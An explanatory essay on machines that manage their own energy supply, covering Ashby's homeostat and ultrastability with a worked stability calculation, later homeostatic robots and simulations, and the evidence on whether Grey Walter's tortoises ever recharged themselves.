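# Machines that must keep themselves powered: from Ashby's homeostat to robots that digest food

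## What does it mean for a machine to sustain itself?

Since the 1940s engineers have built machines that manage part of their own energy supply. Some drive to a charger when the battery runs low. A few carry bacteria that turn dead flies into electric current. The practical aim is a robot that can work unattended for a long time. Philosophers are also interested, because an animal's need for food seems to have something to do with why anything matters to the animal, which raises the question of whether a machine's need for current could help make things matter to the machine.

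Machines and organisms can need energy in very different ways. A wall clock plugged into the mains does nothing to obtain its current. If someone unplugs it, it stops undamaged, and it starts again when it is plugged back in. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery can break off its work and drive to a charger when its charge runs low. People built the charger, pay for the electricity and replace the battery when it wears out, but the robot makes the trip itself. A bacterium in sugary water has no such help. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, describes how it tends to keep swimming while it moves towards stronger sugar, and how it stops, tumbles and swims off again when it moves towards weaker sugar. The sugar powers the swimming and also provides material for the membrane and proteins that the bacterium constantly rebuilds.

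### Needing energy and getting it

Energy dependence means needing a supply of energy in order to work or to exist. The wall clock has it, as does every running machine, so knowing that a machine would stop without power tells us very little about it. Boden (1998) makes this point about computer programs in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, a philosophical study of artificial life. Some researchers have claimed that creatures made only of code could literally be alive, and they defend the claim by pointing out that the computers these creatures exist in need energy to run. Boden agrees that they do, but denies that this settles much. Energy dependence is the weakest of the three senses of metabolism she distinguishes, and even a volcano, which does not budget its energy, needs energy to exist.

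Bickhard makes a finer distinction, between things that last when left alone and things that do not. An atom sealed off from its surroundings remains stable because breaking it up would take energy, but a candle flame sealed off in the same way goes out. The flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state towards which an isolated process drifts, and something has to keep it there. Pumps and reservoirs outside a laboratory vat can do this for a chemical process inside it. The flame does part of this work itself, since its heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporises fresh wax and sets up the air current that brings in oxygen. But it cannot do anything different when the wax runs low, whereas the bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling depending on whether the sugar concentration around it is rising or falling.

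Robots fit this scheme awkwardly. A robot's metal frame is stable in the way an atom is and will last for years in a cupboard, but its activity is more like the process in the vat and stops when the current stops.

A machine has energetic autonomy to the extent that it obtains its own energy from its surroundings with little or no human help. According to *Energy Autonomy*, an undated page from a robotics laboratory at the University of the West of England, robots will have to extract energy from the environment and will meet many of the problems that animals meet. The laboratory's EcoBot II ran on dead flies or rotten fruit, using eight microbial fuel cells. In these cells, bacteria break down organic matter and pass electrons to an electrode, producing current. Such a robot needs no wall socket, but it may well need someone to supply the flies, which would make its autonomy only partial.

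Sustaining itself also differs from autonomy in the usual sense of self-government. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) measures self-government by how far a creature's responses pass through inner mechanisms shaped by its past, how far those mechanisms arose within the creature, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. A toy car with a solar panel and a remote control gets its own energy but has almost no autonomy in this sense, while a program that rewrites its own rules may have a good deal of it and still depend entirely on mains power.

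### Staying within limits

Homeostasis means keeping certain quantities within limits by actions that counter disturbances. Blood sugar is a standard example. When it falls, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. When it rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Falling blood sugar also makes an animal hungry, so it looks for food. The definition covers both corrections inside the body and those that involve the surroundings, so a robot driving to its charger can count as homeostasis.

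The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called a quantity an "essential variable" if it must stay within limits for an organism to survive, as body temperature must. Outside those limits, the organism faces "disintegration and/or loss of identity", as the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo put it in lecture slides (2006).

Ashby thought that experiments could identify the essential variables. The experimenter pushes a variable far from its usual value. The variable is not essential if the organism returns to normal, but it is if the deviation grows until the organism has become something very different, such as a corpse. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, whereas dropping his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him. The test gives a rough ranking more than a sharp division. It also shows that a large change in one essential variable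 leads to large changes in others. When a rat's heart stops, for example, its breathing stops and its body cools to room temperature.

### Physical variables and vital ones

When people apply this vocabulary to machines, they often confuse whether a variable is physical with whether it is vital. A variable is vital if the machine's continuation depends on it.

A thermostat on a water bath regulates a physical quantity, the temperature of the water, that is not vital to the thermostat itself. If the bath goes cold, the thermostat is unharmed, and only the people who wanted hot water are affected. The charge in a robot's battery is both physical and vital to the robot, which stops when the charge runs out.

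A simulated variable is a number in a program that stands for a bodily quantity, and a programmer can reset it without changing any physical body. Boden discusses *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose inhabitants, the norns, have a modelled biochemistry of 255 "chemicals", with reactions that stand for glucose metabolism, toxins and antibodies. She notes that it contains no actual glucose. Some robots with real motors also have a simulated hunger value in their software. A battery gauge reading is also a number in a program, but it measures an actual charge. Overwriting the reading may cause the robot to misjudge when to recharge, but it doesn't change how much charge the battery holds.

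A simulated variable can be vital to a robot in a limited sense. If a programmer writes a rule that permanently cuts the robot's power when its hunger value reaches zero, the robot depends on that value to keep running. The programmer could end this dependence by deleting one line of code, but could not end the robot's need for electricity that way.

"Continuation" also needs defining, because it can refer to a robot's activity or to its body. When the battery runs out, the activity stops but the body remains, so someone can recharge the robot a month later and it can carry on. (Some kinds of battery are damaged by being left empty, but the frame and motors are not.) An animal that starves loses its activity and, soon afterwards, its body. A robot needs charge to act but hardly needs it to keep its body intact. The definitions do not settle whether depending on charge for activity alone could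 give a robot anything to lose.

### Stakes and feelings

A stake is something that can go well or badly for the system itself, and not only for its owner or an observer. A cow's illness is bad for the cow as well as the farmer, while a tractor's breakdown is bad only for the farmer, whose harvest is late.

Philosophers disagree about how simple a thing can be and still have something at stake. Biosemiotics, a school of thought that sees meaning in all living systems, includes even bacteria. As Froese, Karelin and Ikegami present this view in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, a bacterium encounters glucose as something worth pursuing, not as a neutral feature of its surroundings. Bickhard starts with something simpler, a flame. Unlike an atom, a flame needs upkeep, so whatever helps keep it burning serves a function relative to the flame. He offers this asymmetry as the basis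 for the difference between better and worse. But *Living systems*, a paper from the University of Edinburgh, begins by noting that we do not say a candle flame consumes its wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Most people would not say that going out is bad for the flame, either. Anyone who argues that a thing has something at stake because it maintains itself must therefore accept that a flame does too, or explain what a bacterium has that a flame lacks.

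Affect is a narrower notion that covers states that feel good or bad to the one who has them, such as hunger, pain or relief. On many views a drought is bad for an oak, but few people think the oak feels thirsty.

Some theories of emotion tie feeling closely to the upkeep of a body that can fail. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) note that organisms survive by homeostasis, and describe feelings, in organisms capable of mental states, as the mental expression of the state of life in the body. A living body drifts out of its safe range unless something corrects it, and a feeling such as hunger or pain both reflects the drift and moves the animal to act on it. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a Science News article about the proposal, describes feelings as signals that something needs repair. On such a theory, a body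 that nothing could damage would have no use for feelings, whereas a machine that regulates its own condition has at least one of the ingredients. Man and Damasio suggest that "under certain conditions" machines with a process resembling homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation akin to feeling. Although this is a proposal and not a finding, it explains why a philosopher might care how a robot keeps itself charged. If the theory is right, machines that can run out of energy are a sensible place to look for the beginnings of feeling. The theory's defenders need to explain what else feeling requires if these machines plainly have none.

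### Four questions to ask of a machine

We can apply these distinctions to actual machines by asking four questions. Which quantity must stay within limits? What physically happens if it doesn't? Does the machine's own action restore it? Does the machine use energy only to power its behaviour, or also to build and repair its body?

| | Wall clock | Robot with a charger | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
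| Quantity at risk | Mains voltage | Battery charge | Energy and material from sugar |
| Outside its limits | The clock stops | The robot stops and its body remains | Repair fails and the cell eventually dies |
| Own action restores it | No | Yes, if it can reach a working charger | Yes, if there is sugar within reach |
| What the energy does | Drives the hands | Drives the motors and the computer | Drives swimming and rebuilds the cell |

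It helps to name exactly which quantity a robot maintains, because descriptions of robots can use "energy" or "hunger" to mean either the charge in a battery or a number in a program, and sometimes switch between the two.

Leaving the limits can also have mild consequences. EcoBot II stores electric charge from its fuel cells in six capacitors. When the charge falls to a low threshold, the robot becomes inactive until the fuel cells have refilled the capacitors to a higher threshold. Running low is a normal part of how this robot works and is far less serious than a rat's heart stopping.

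A robot can recharge without its own movement helping to restore its energy. EcoBot II drives towards light, but its current comes from bacteria feeding on flies or fruit, so driving uses charge and brings in no food. Its capacitors refill because the bacteria keep working while the robot stands still. A robot that reaches a charger does restore its energy through its own movement, but a circuit designed to bring it home on a low battery does not prove that it ever arrived and charged.

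Bich (2024) describes living systems as made of soft components that constantly degrade and change, so an organism has to spend energy maintaining its body even when it does nothing else. A robot's parts also wear out, though slowly, and its battery does not repair them. Boden denies that present robots have bodies at all, because she defines a body as the physical side of a living system, which that system's own metabolism creates and maintains. A robot does have a body in the everyday sense, but a factory made it and a technician repairs it.

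## What did Ashby's homeostat keep within limits?

Ashby's homeostat kept four pivoted magnets near the middle of their swing. After he reversed some of its wiring, it could find new connections that brought the magnets back there. He built it to show how a system could keep its own variables within limits without anyone working out the right connections beforehand.

At the time, Ashby worked at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital near Gloucester. His daughter Jill, in *Biography*, writes that he and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, built the machine as a sideline over about three months. They used four former RAF bomb control units, along with valves and liquid-filled potentiometers. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, follows the design through Ashby's notebooks from its first entry, on 19 November 1946. On 16 March 1948, after wiring mistakes and a burn-out, Ashby noted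 that the machine worked.

### Four units and their switches

Each of the four units had a magnet on top, which carried a vane and a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough made the voltage in the water change steadily from one end to the other, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on where the magnet pointed. A valve (a glass amplifying tube) turned this voltage into the unit's output current. Ashby (1952) explains in *Design for a Brain* that the current was zero when the magnet was central and grew roughly in proportion to how far the magnet turned from the centre. The current's direction depended on which way the magnet had turned.

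Each unit sent its current to the other three and back to itself. Four coils beside each magnet received the incoming currents, and the magnet turned according to their sum. Before reaching its coil, each current passed through a commutator, which set its direction, and a potentiometer, which set its strength. The machine had sixteen connections with two controls each, so Ashby had 32 settings to adjust by hand. With some settings, the magnets moved to the centre and resisted any push away from it. With others, a small displacement grew, and the magnets swung outwards faster and faster.

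The homeostat differed from an ordinary feedback device because each of its units had a uniselector, a switch that steps from one position to the next. Ashby could route currents through the uniselectors instead of the hand controls. Each uniselector had 25 positions, and he took their component values from a published table of random numbers. The four uniselectors together had 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations, the figure in his book.

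A uniselector moved only when its magnet had swung about 45 degrees from the centre. The output current was then strong enough to close a relay, and the uniselector stepped forward every two or three seconds while the relay stayed closed. Haug describes this less precisely, saying that the machine cycles through its random values whenever the output is not zero. In Ashby's description, the ordinary currents dealt with small deflections without moving the switches.

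The homeostat therefore had two feedback loops. One ran all the time, from the magnets through the currents and back to the magnets. The other started only when a magnet moved too far from the centre, and it changed the connections through which those currents flowed. Ashby called this ultrastability. Whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, an ultrastable system changes its own internal connections until it finds stable ones. In the homeostat, the switch kept moving to its next random value until the magnet stayed near the centre, and nothing in the machine calculated which connections would be better.

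In the simplest demonstration, Ashby connected a single unit to itself. He pushed the magnet aside and it came back. Then he reversed the polarity of the connection, so that any deflection grew. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the polarity again, three switch positions failed before a fourth worked.

He also tried complications he had not thought of until the machine was complete. With three units running stably, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The magnets swung away from the centre, the switches stepped to new connections, and the system settled again. When he lifted the fibre off, the system became unstable again, because the new connections worked only with the fibre in place.

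Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes any roll worse and goes on doing so to the end. A homeostat in the same position would also begin by making the roll worse, but the growing roll would set its switches moving until one of the settings levelled the plane. (The plane would need enough height for this.)

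### Which connections settle?

A small calculation shows why some connections hold the magnets steady and others don't. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, takes the equation of the machine from the appendix to Ashby's book:

ẍᵢ = h Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of needle i, which turns with the magnet. Its velocity is ẋᵢ and its acceleration is ẍᵢ. aᵢₖ gives the strength and direction of the connection from unit k to unit i. The constant h sets how strongly the currents turn the needle, and j sets how strongly drag slows it. Battle checked in simulation that h and j can both be 1.

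Take two units, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each unit's connection to itself is −1, which pushes its needle back towards the centre. The connection from unit 1 to unit 2 is a₂₁ = 2, so a deflection of needle 1 pushes needle 2 the same way. The uniselector controls the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, a₁₂. With h = j = 1 the equations are:

ẍ₁ = −x₁ + a₁₂x₂ − ẋ₁

ẍ₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ − ẋ₂

For certain combinations of needle positions, the connections produce a push equal to the same combination multiplied by a number μ. This number is an eigenvalue of the connection matrix. It can be complex, which corresponds to needles that swing back and forth with one lagging another. If a combination changes over time as e^(λt), its velocity is λ times its position and its acceleration is λ² times its position. The equation then reduces to λ² + λ = μ.

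The needles settle if every λ has a negative real part, and they run away if any λ has a positive one. On the border between these outcomes, λ is a purely imaginary number iω, and the needles swing for ever at the same width. Substituting iω for λ gives μ = −ω² + iω, so the system is stable only if the real part of each eigenvalue μ is less than minus the square of its imaginary part.

In this example the eigenvalues are −1 ± √(2a₁₂), and three values of a₁₂ give three kinds of behaviour.

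| a₁₂ | Eigenvalues | Real part must be below | What the needles do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and −3 | 0 | Run away, because 1 is above 0 |
| −2 | −1 ± 2i | −4 | Swing ever more widely, because −1 is above −4 |
| −0.25 | −1 ± 0.71i | −0.5 | Settle, because −1 is below −0.5 |

When a₁₂ is 2, each needle pushes the other further in the direction it is already going, and the self-connections are too weak to stop them. When a₁₂ is −2, needle 2 pushes needle 1 back so hard that each full swing is nearly six times as wide as the one before. When a₁₂ is −0.25, the push is gentler, and each swing is less than half as wide as the last.

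If a uniselector stepped through these three values in this order, the machine would leave its limits twice and then stop switching. Any value between −0.5 and 0.5 would work. If the switch positions were spread evenly between −2 and 2, about one in four would be in this range, so a blind search would not take long.

Drag from the water in the troughs also affected stability. At a₁₂ = −2 the needles overshoot because they have inertia, but a drag constant j above 2 would make them settle. Ashby showed that when drag is very large, the inertia can be ignored and the system is stable whenever all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

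### What was at risk?

The homeostat kept the physical angles of its four magnets within limits, using its own currents and switches to restore them. Ashby calls these angles "main variables" when he describes the machine, while Battle treats them as essential variables. Calling them essential is questionable if the word means that survival depends on them.

When a magnet passed 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch moved, but the machine was undamaged and its current kept flowing. Ashby thought an organism has to change its behaviour well before it reaches a fatal limit, so that it can try something else while it is still alive. The homeostat had a switching point but no fatal limit beyond it. The angles also fail Ashby's test for essential variables, because a magnet pushed all the way over would normally come back once the switches had found a suitable setting. But if someone had cut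 the supply voltage, all four units would have stopped.

The machine did nothing to secure that voltage. Its valves needed supplies at 150 and 180 volts, and no movement of the magnets could connect or replenish them. Ashby deliberately left energy out of his theory, writing that his concept of a self-contained system "makes no reference to energy or its conservation, treating it as irrelevant". He argues that the blood already brings the brain plenty of glucose and oxygen, and that the hard problem is to explain how activity becomes coordinated. His example is a car with a full tank and no driver, which will probably wreck itself sooner if it is moving than standing still.

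The homeostat did not use energy to maintain its body either. The current turned magnets and moved switches, while Ashby and his helpers corrected the wiring and fitted the fuses. The machine also could not protect itself from flooding by changing its uniselector settings. Ashby left it at the University of Illinois when he retired in 1970, and, according to Jill, a flood apparently damaged it soon afterwards.

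Ashby also chose which quantities had limits and what those limits were, and he showed how much depended on such choices. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps only those connections that hold its variables between 0 and 10, and it receives a signal of 5a − 20, where a is some quantity in its surroundings. The system will settle on connections that hold a between 4 and 6, because the signal stays between 0 and 10 only when a is in that range. If someone changes the signal to 5a + 5, the same system will hold a between −1 and 1, so a person who controls the signal can set the system's goal. Ashby thought natural selection had shaped the limits in animals, along with the rest of their inherited mechanism. The difference between limits shaped by natural selection and limits chosen by a human designer matters in Di Paolo's later work.

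In one demonstration, Ashby trained the homeostat by punishment, in a thin sense of the word. He moved magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 to an extreme position, which set the switches stepping. After two punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later tests. Ashby remarks that when a psychologist says the trainer has punished the animal, this is equivalent to saying that the system has settings that make it unstable. This may be a fair account of how punishment changes behaviour, but it doesn't require the extreme position to be bad for the machine, and there is no reason to think that having a magnet at 45 degrees was bad for the homeostat.

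### The sceptics and Ashby's reply

In January 1949, Time's *Science* column reported Ashby's view that the homeostat was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain so far designed, and that it "really thinks", at least in the sense of acting on its own. Haug quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, as calling ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

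Other scientists were harder to convince. In March 1952 Ashby presented the homeostat in New York at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics. Jill quotes a later account by Di Paolo and Inman Harvey, who say the audience reacted as if to a sleight of hand. Learning and adaptation seemed too complex to come from undirected random changes.

The sceptics had a point about large systems, and Ashby had already made it in *Design for a Brain*. He supposed that each random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that finding a setting that suits one environment takes a second on average. Finding one that suits three environments at once would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty would take about 3,200,000,000 centuries. He also concluded that a homeostat with a hundred units, all connected to one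 another, would have practically no chance of settling.

Ashby also found that the homeostat failed completely until it succeeded completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Another weakness was that when the homeostat adapted to a second environment, it usually lost its adaptation to the first and had to start again from nothing. A child, by contrast, still knows what two times two is after learning what two times three is. Much of the rest of the book is about systems whose parts are partly independent, so that one part can adapt without disrupting the others' adaptations.

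Ashby's defence was that he wanted to copy the brain, including its failures, whereas an engineer designing a calculator wants it to outperform the brain. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid an action that suddenly released a powerful spring and dragged its magnets from the centre, because no earlier deviation would have set its switches moving. Ashby observed that animals fail in similar situations, which is why traps can catch them.

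Ashby had worked out the principle of ultrastability on paper and built the machine to test his reasoning independently. In *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, Asaro similarly interprets the homeostat, and the robot tortoises that Ashby's colleague Grey Walter was building at the time, as working models that helped brain scientists connect what neurons do with how animals behave.

This answers the charge of sleight of hand well. The switches in the demonstrations stepped blindly, and stable behaviour still followed. Random change is therefore enough for adaptation in a small system, provided that something keeps the changes going until one of them works. However, the demonstration didn't need the machine to be in any danger, and a simulation could have shown the same mechanism, with numbers in place of the magnets' angles. In 1946 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote to Ashby advising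 him to simulate the device on the ACE computer instead of building it.

### A robot that circles a lamp

Ashby imagined a homeostat that could move around. He wrote that if its limits applied to brightness, it would seek well-lit places, and that a red filter in the path of the light would make it seek red ones. Battle built a robot like this more than sixty years later.

The robot had two motors, which steered it by running at different speeds, and a homeostat unit for each motor. A program on the robot simulated the units, without magnets or water, by solving Ashby's equation step by step, and used the results as motor speeds. Battle cut the direct connections between the units, so one could affect the other only by moving the robot and changing the light that reached its sensors. The program used four photocells around the body to work out the direction of a single lamp and, separately,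 the brightness of the light, regardless of which way the robot faced.

Brightness was the main essential variable, and it had to stay above 0.1 on the program's scale. Battle also set limits on the two motor units so that they could not stick at full speed. Each trial lasted three seconds, and if a variable went outside its limits, the program chose new random connection strengths. Battle counted a set of connections as stable if it lasted 20 trials, or one minute.

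The robot found many stable solutions, but in many of them it spun on the spot. Spinning satisfies the rule because a robot that stays in place keeps its light level constant. Battle calls such solutions degenerate and analyses a more interesting one, in which the robot drove backwards around the lamp, circling it about every 6.7 seconds. In the 30 seconds of this run that he plots, the brightness never fell below the minimum. He doesn't report how often the search led to an orbit rather than a spin, so the result shows that the method can find an orbit but not that it does so reliably.

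Some of the robot's success came from parts that the random search could not change. Battle fixed each motor unit's feedback to itself at −0.7 and kept the brightness signal at full strength. He also wrote a separate routine that drove the robot back to a set distance from the lamp whenever it strayed too far. The robot's photocells were sensors and did not supply power, so when it wandered into the dark, it got new connections but lost no source of energy.

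### Adapting to inverted vision

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) moved the limits inside a simulated robot's nervous system. A network of artificial neurons controlled the robot, whose task was to approach a series of lights. When a neuron's activity went outside its bounds, the connections around that neuron became able to change. This is Ashby's second feedback loop at the scale of a single cell, except that the connections change locally, whereas Ashby used a switch that stepped to a new random value.

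Di Paolo used artificial evolution to design the network, repeatedly selecting and varying the better performers. He selected for both approaching lights over a long period and keeping the neurons within their bounds. Then he swapped left and right in the robots' vision, so that a light on the left affected them as if it were on the right. At first the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases the neurons also went out of bounds and their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached lights again. They also adapted eventually when he drastically changed the strength of the signals from their sensors or to their motors.

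Recovering from inverted vision is more impressive than settling four magnets, because the robots regained a skill. Di Paolo calls the results promising but preliminary and says they leave a series of questions unsolved. Later simulations took up the idea. Santos, Husbands and Froese used the same inversion in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* to ask whether an agent's original pattern of neural activity changes once the agent has adapted to a new situation. Iizuka and Di Paolo gave a simulated agent two separate regions of stable neural activity, as a minimal model of how a preference between two kinds of behaviour could arise.

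The limits in Di Paolo's experiment applied to simulated variables. Keeping a neuron's activity within limits differs from reaching a light, but the two went together because he had selected robots that did both, so his qualification "in most cases" matters. If inverted vision ruined a robot's steering but left its neurons within their limits, nothing would trigger the changes it needed, and it could go on missing the light indefinitely.

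## Did Grey Walter's tortoises ever feed themselves?

Ashby's homeostat did nothing to secure its own current. Grey Walter's Elsie, a small wheeled robot of the same period, was designed to drive into a lighted hutch and recharge when its battery ran low. Nobody has found a record of Elsie completing the whole cycle.

Elsie's builder, William Grey Walter, was a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol who studied the electrical activity of the brain. He could not build a model with as many parts as a brain, so he asked whether complicated behaviour might depend less on the number of nerve cells than on how richly they connect. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) describes how Walter began with an imaginary creature that had two nerve cells. These allowed seven modes: neither cell active, only the first active, only the second active, both active independently,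 the first driving the second, the second driving the first, or each driving the other. In the last mode, the creature would alternate between two kinds of behaviour.

Walter built two robots at home in 1948 and 1949 with his wife Vivian's help, and called them tortoises. Their names, Elmer and Elsie, came from "electromechanical robots, light-sensitive, with internal and external stability", and the recharging scheme was meant to provide the internal stability. According to the Grey Walter Online Archive's *Background information*, his technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six better-made tortoises in 1951. Three of them were shown at the Festival of Britain. Nobody saw Elmer or Elsie after that year.

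### Two valves, two relays and two motors

*The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's book *The Living Brain* (1953), describes a robot with two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two "nerve cells" (valves) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor). *Machina speculatrix* was Walter's mock-Latin name for the species.

A single front wheel pulled the robot. The photocell sat on the wheel's upright spindle, so it always faced the way the wheel pointed, and a shroud kept out light from other directions. The steering motor could turn the spindle through full circles, but only in one direction.

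Each valve controlled a relay. When enough current flowed through the valve, the relay closed and powered the driving motor, and when the current dropped, the relay opened and powered the steering motor instead. Relay 1 supplied its motor through a small headlamp and a resistor, which cut the power to about half, while relay 2 supplied full power. The robot's behaviour depended on which relays were closed. Walter labelled the resulting patterns E, P, N and O in typed operating notes from about 1960, which Holland prints in full.

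| Pattern | What sets it off | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, exploring | Darkness | Closed | Open | Half speed | Full speed |
| P, approaching | Moderate light | Closed | Closed | Full speed | Off |
| N, turning away | Bright light | Open | Closed | Full speed | Half speed |
| O, escaping obstacles | Contact or a steep slope | Alternates | Alternates, opposite to relay 1 | Half, then full speed | Full, then half speed |

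David Buckley's *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) traces the currents behind each row. In the dark, valve 1 conducts strongly and holds relay 1 closed. The resulting low voltage at the valve's output keeps valve 2 almost shut off, so relay 2 stays open. The robot creeps forward while its front wheel turns round and round, so it follows a looping path.

Moderate light on the photocell reduces the current through valve 1, but not enough to open relay 1. The voltage at the valve's output rises, and valve 2 amplifies the change, which closes relay 2. Steering stops and the robot drives off at full speed. But the wheel has usually stopped at a slight angle, so the robot gradually veers until the photocell loses the light. Relay 2 then opens and the wheel turns again until the photocell faces the lamp. Each correction points the robot more directly at the lamp, so it gets there in a series of slightly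 crooked runs.

A lamp looks four times as bright from half the distance. Close to a bright lamp, the light reduces the current through valve 1 enough to open relay 1 without any contribution from valve 2. The steering motor starts at half speed while the driving motor keeps running at full speed, and the robot swerves away. In his notes, Walter described this as seeking an optimum light, not a maximum.

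The obstacle pattern used the same parts differently. The robot's shell hung on a rubber mount, and any large movement closed a switch that connected the output of valve 2 to the input of valve 1. Each valve then drove the other, as in the last of Walter's seven modes, and the relays changed over about once a second. The robot alternated between turning hard while pushing gently and pushing hard while turning gently, until it got clear. Meanwhile, the circuit did not respond to light. That helped a tortoise get round a table leg between it and a lamp, but a tortoise stuck in a corner could keep draining its battery with the lamp in full view.

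### Hunger without a gauge

Walter fitted Elsie's hutch with a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger. A tortoise with a full battery would drive towards the lamp, then swerve away when the light became too bright at close range. As the battery ran down, the valves would amplify less, until the lamp could no longer open relay 1. The robot would then keep approaching and enter the hutch, where the charging system would disable its motors until the battery was full. With the amplification back to normal, the lamp would repel the robot again, driving it out of the hutch.

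Two features of the circuit could explain the fall in amplification. The 6-volt battery that ran the motors also heated the valves' filaments, and a cooler filament releases fewer electrons. The photocell used the same battery to hold back the current through valve 1, so a lower voltage would make it harder for light to open relay 1. A separate 45-volt battery supplied the valves' main current, and presumably someone had to replace it.

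The tortoises' circuit has no sense of hunger, although a newspaper story of the time reported Walter as saying that his machines had the senses of "sight, hunger, touch, and memory". Neither the photocell nor the touch switch measures the battery, and no signal in the robot represents a low charge. A low battery changes the robot's behaviour directly, by weakening the valves that respond to light, so the robot can go closer to a lamp before the light is too strong. Ending a charge was different, because something in the charging system had to respond to a full battery to release the robot.

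Lower amplification also makes a distant lamp harder to detect. Relay 1 depends on one stage of amplification and relay 2 on both. Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, that a charged tortoise first responds to the hutch lamp from 8 feet away and swerves at 2 feet. If the amplification of each valve halves, opening relay 1 takes twice as much light, so the robot swerves at about 1.4 feet. Closing relay 2 takes four times as much, so the robot first responds at 4 feet. If the charger is 1.5 feet from the lamp, the weakened robot can now reach it, but only if it wanders within 4 feet of the lamp.

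A tortoise with a low battery would lose its aversion to other lamps as well as to the hutch, so it would drive up to a reading lamp just as readily and get no charge from it. The scheme could keep the battery charged only in a room where someone had put the charger beside a suitable lamp and kept other lamps out of the way.

K. H. Fletcher gave a different explanation in a July 1951 article in *Research*, which Buckley quotes. When a bright light opens relay 1, the steering motor gets its current through the headlamp and the resistor. Fletcher suggested that a weak battery may not supply enough current to turn the motor. Relay 1 would still open, but the wheel wouldn't turn and the robot would carry straight on into the hutch, again without any gauge of its battery's charge.

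The headlamp could show which explanation was right. If the amplification has fallen, both relays stay closed as the robot nears the hutch, and relay 2 short-circuits the headlamp, which stays dark. If Fletcher is right, relay 1 opens and current flows through the headlamp to the stalled motor, so the headlamp should glow, if only dimly.

Buckley wonders whether Fletcher saw a tortoise enter the hutch on a low battery and guessed at the cause. If so, the article would be the closest thing to an eyewitness report, but it mixes features of different machines. Only Elmer and Elsie had pneumatic tyres, while the pair of pentodes (a type of valve) matches the 1951 tortoises. Fletcher also wrote only that the supply "may be insufficient", which sounds more like an inference from the circuit than an observation.

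### Films, photographs and a burnt hutch

Holland found no record that the full cycle ever completely succeeded. The evidence that looks most direct is a 1950 BBC newsreel, the only known surviving film of Elmer and Elsie. Its commentator says that when Elsie's batteries begin to fail, "she automatically runs home to her kennel for charging up". Elsie does head straight for the hutch on screen, but a tortoise steering itself would normally approach in crooked runs. Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight path. He also found that part of the film runs at double speed and that one of the tortoises failed to escape from obstacles. The newsreel shows what Walter intended, but it is not evidence that a low battery brought Elsie home.

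Long-exposure photographs from about the same time are better evidence. Walter mounted candles on the tortoises' backs, so that each robot left a trail of light across the picture. Two of these photographs show Elsie entering the hutch from different starting points. An institute manuscript from 1953 or later, which Walter wrote or at least approved, describes them under the heading "Simple goal-seeking". In its account, Elsie starts in the dark, finds a beam of light and follows it into the "feeding hutch". It does not mention the state of the battery, so the photographs could either support the scheme or count against it. Elsie should have entered if the battery was low, but the lamp should have kept the robot out if the battery was full.

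The photographs may not show bright light repelling a tortoise. In one, Elsie approaches a lamp and circles it at a distance, which the manuscript presents as a search for the best level of light. Holland points out that the robot could have made the same track without pattern N, by losing its aim and scanning for the lamp again.

Walter's manuscript also goes beyond the evidence in describing a special dance in front of a mirror. The headlamp goes out whenever the photocell detects its reflection, then comes on again, and Walter suggests that this might count as self-recognition. In the surviving mirror photograph, the candle is far brighter than the headlamp and stays lit throughout. Holland thinks the track looks more like a tortoise driving at a reflected light, bumping into the glass and backing off. The dance may have happened on other occasions, but Walter's accounts of the tortoises'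 behaviour, including the recharging, need independent support.

The charger did not last long. The lamp set the original hutch on fire, and the replacement had a lamp but never a charger. The Science Museum Group's catalogue record, *Hutch, with internal light bulb to house a cybernetic tortoise*, dates a surviving hutch to 1951–1952 and mentions no charger. If this hutch is the replacement, automatic charging lasted a few years at most. *M. speculatrix*, a page on the history website Cybernetic Zoo, also states that automatic charging appeared only briefly, with Elsie. Elmer had plugs at the back for charging its batteries.

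Later attempts to see the effect have failed. Buckley reports that a restored tortoise from the 1951 batch did not show it, and that nobody has achieved it with replicas of the Festival tortoises. He suspects that it needs only fine adjustment of the relay contacts and the right level of background light. These failures are evidence against the idea that any working tortoise would recharge itself, but weaker evidence about Elsie, which had a different pair of valves. The restored machine is also too fragile for long experiments. Two replicas built in 1995, Ninja and Amy, have modern motors because the original motors were so unreliable. Fletcher's explanation depends on the steering motor stalling when the supply is weak, so the replicas' better motors could prevent the effect.

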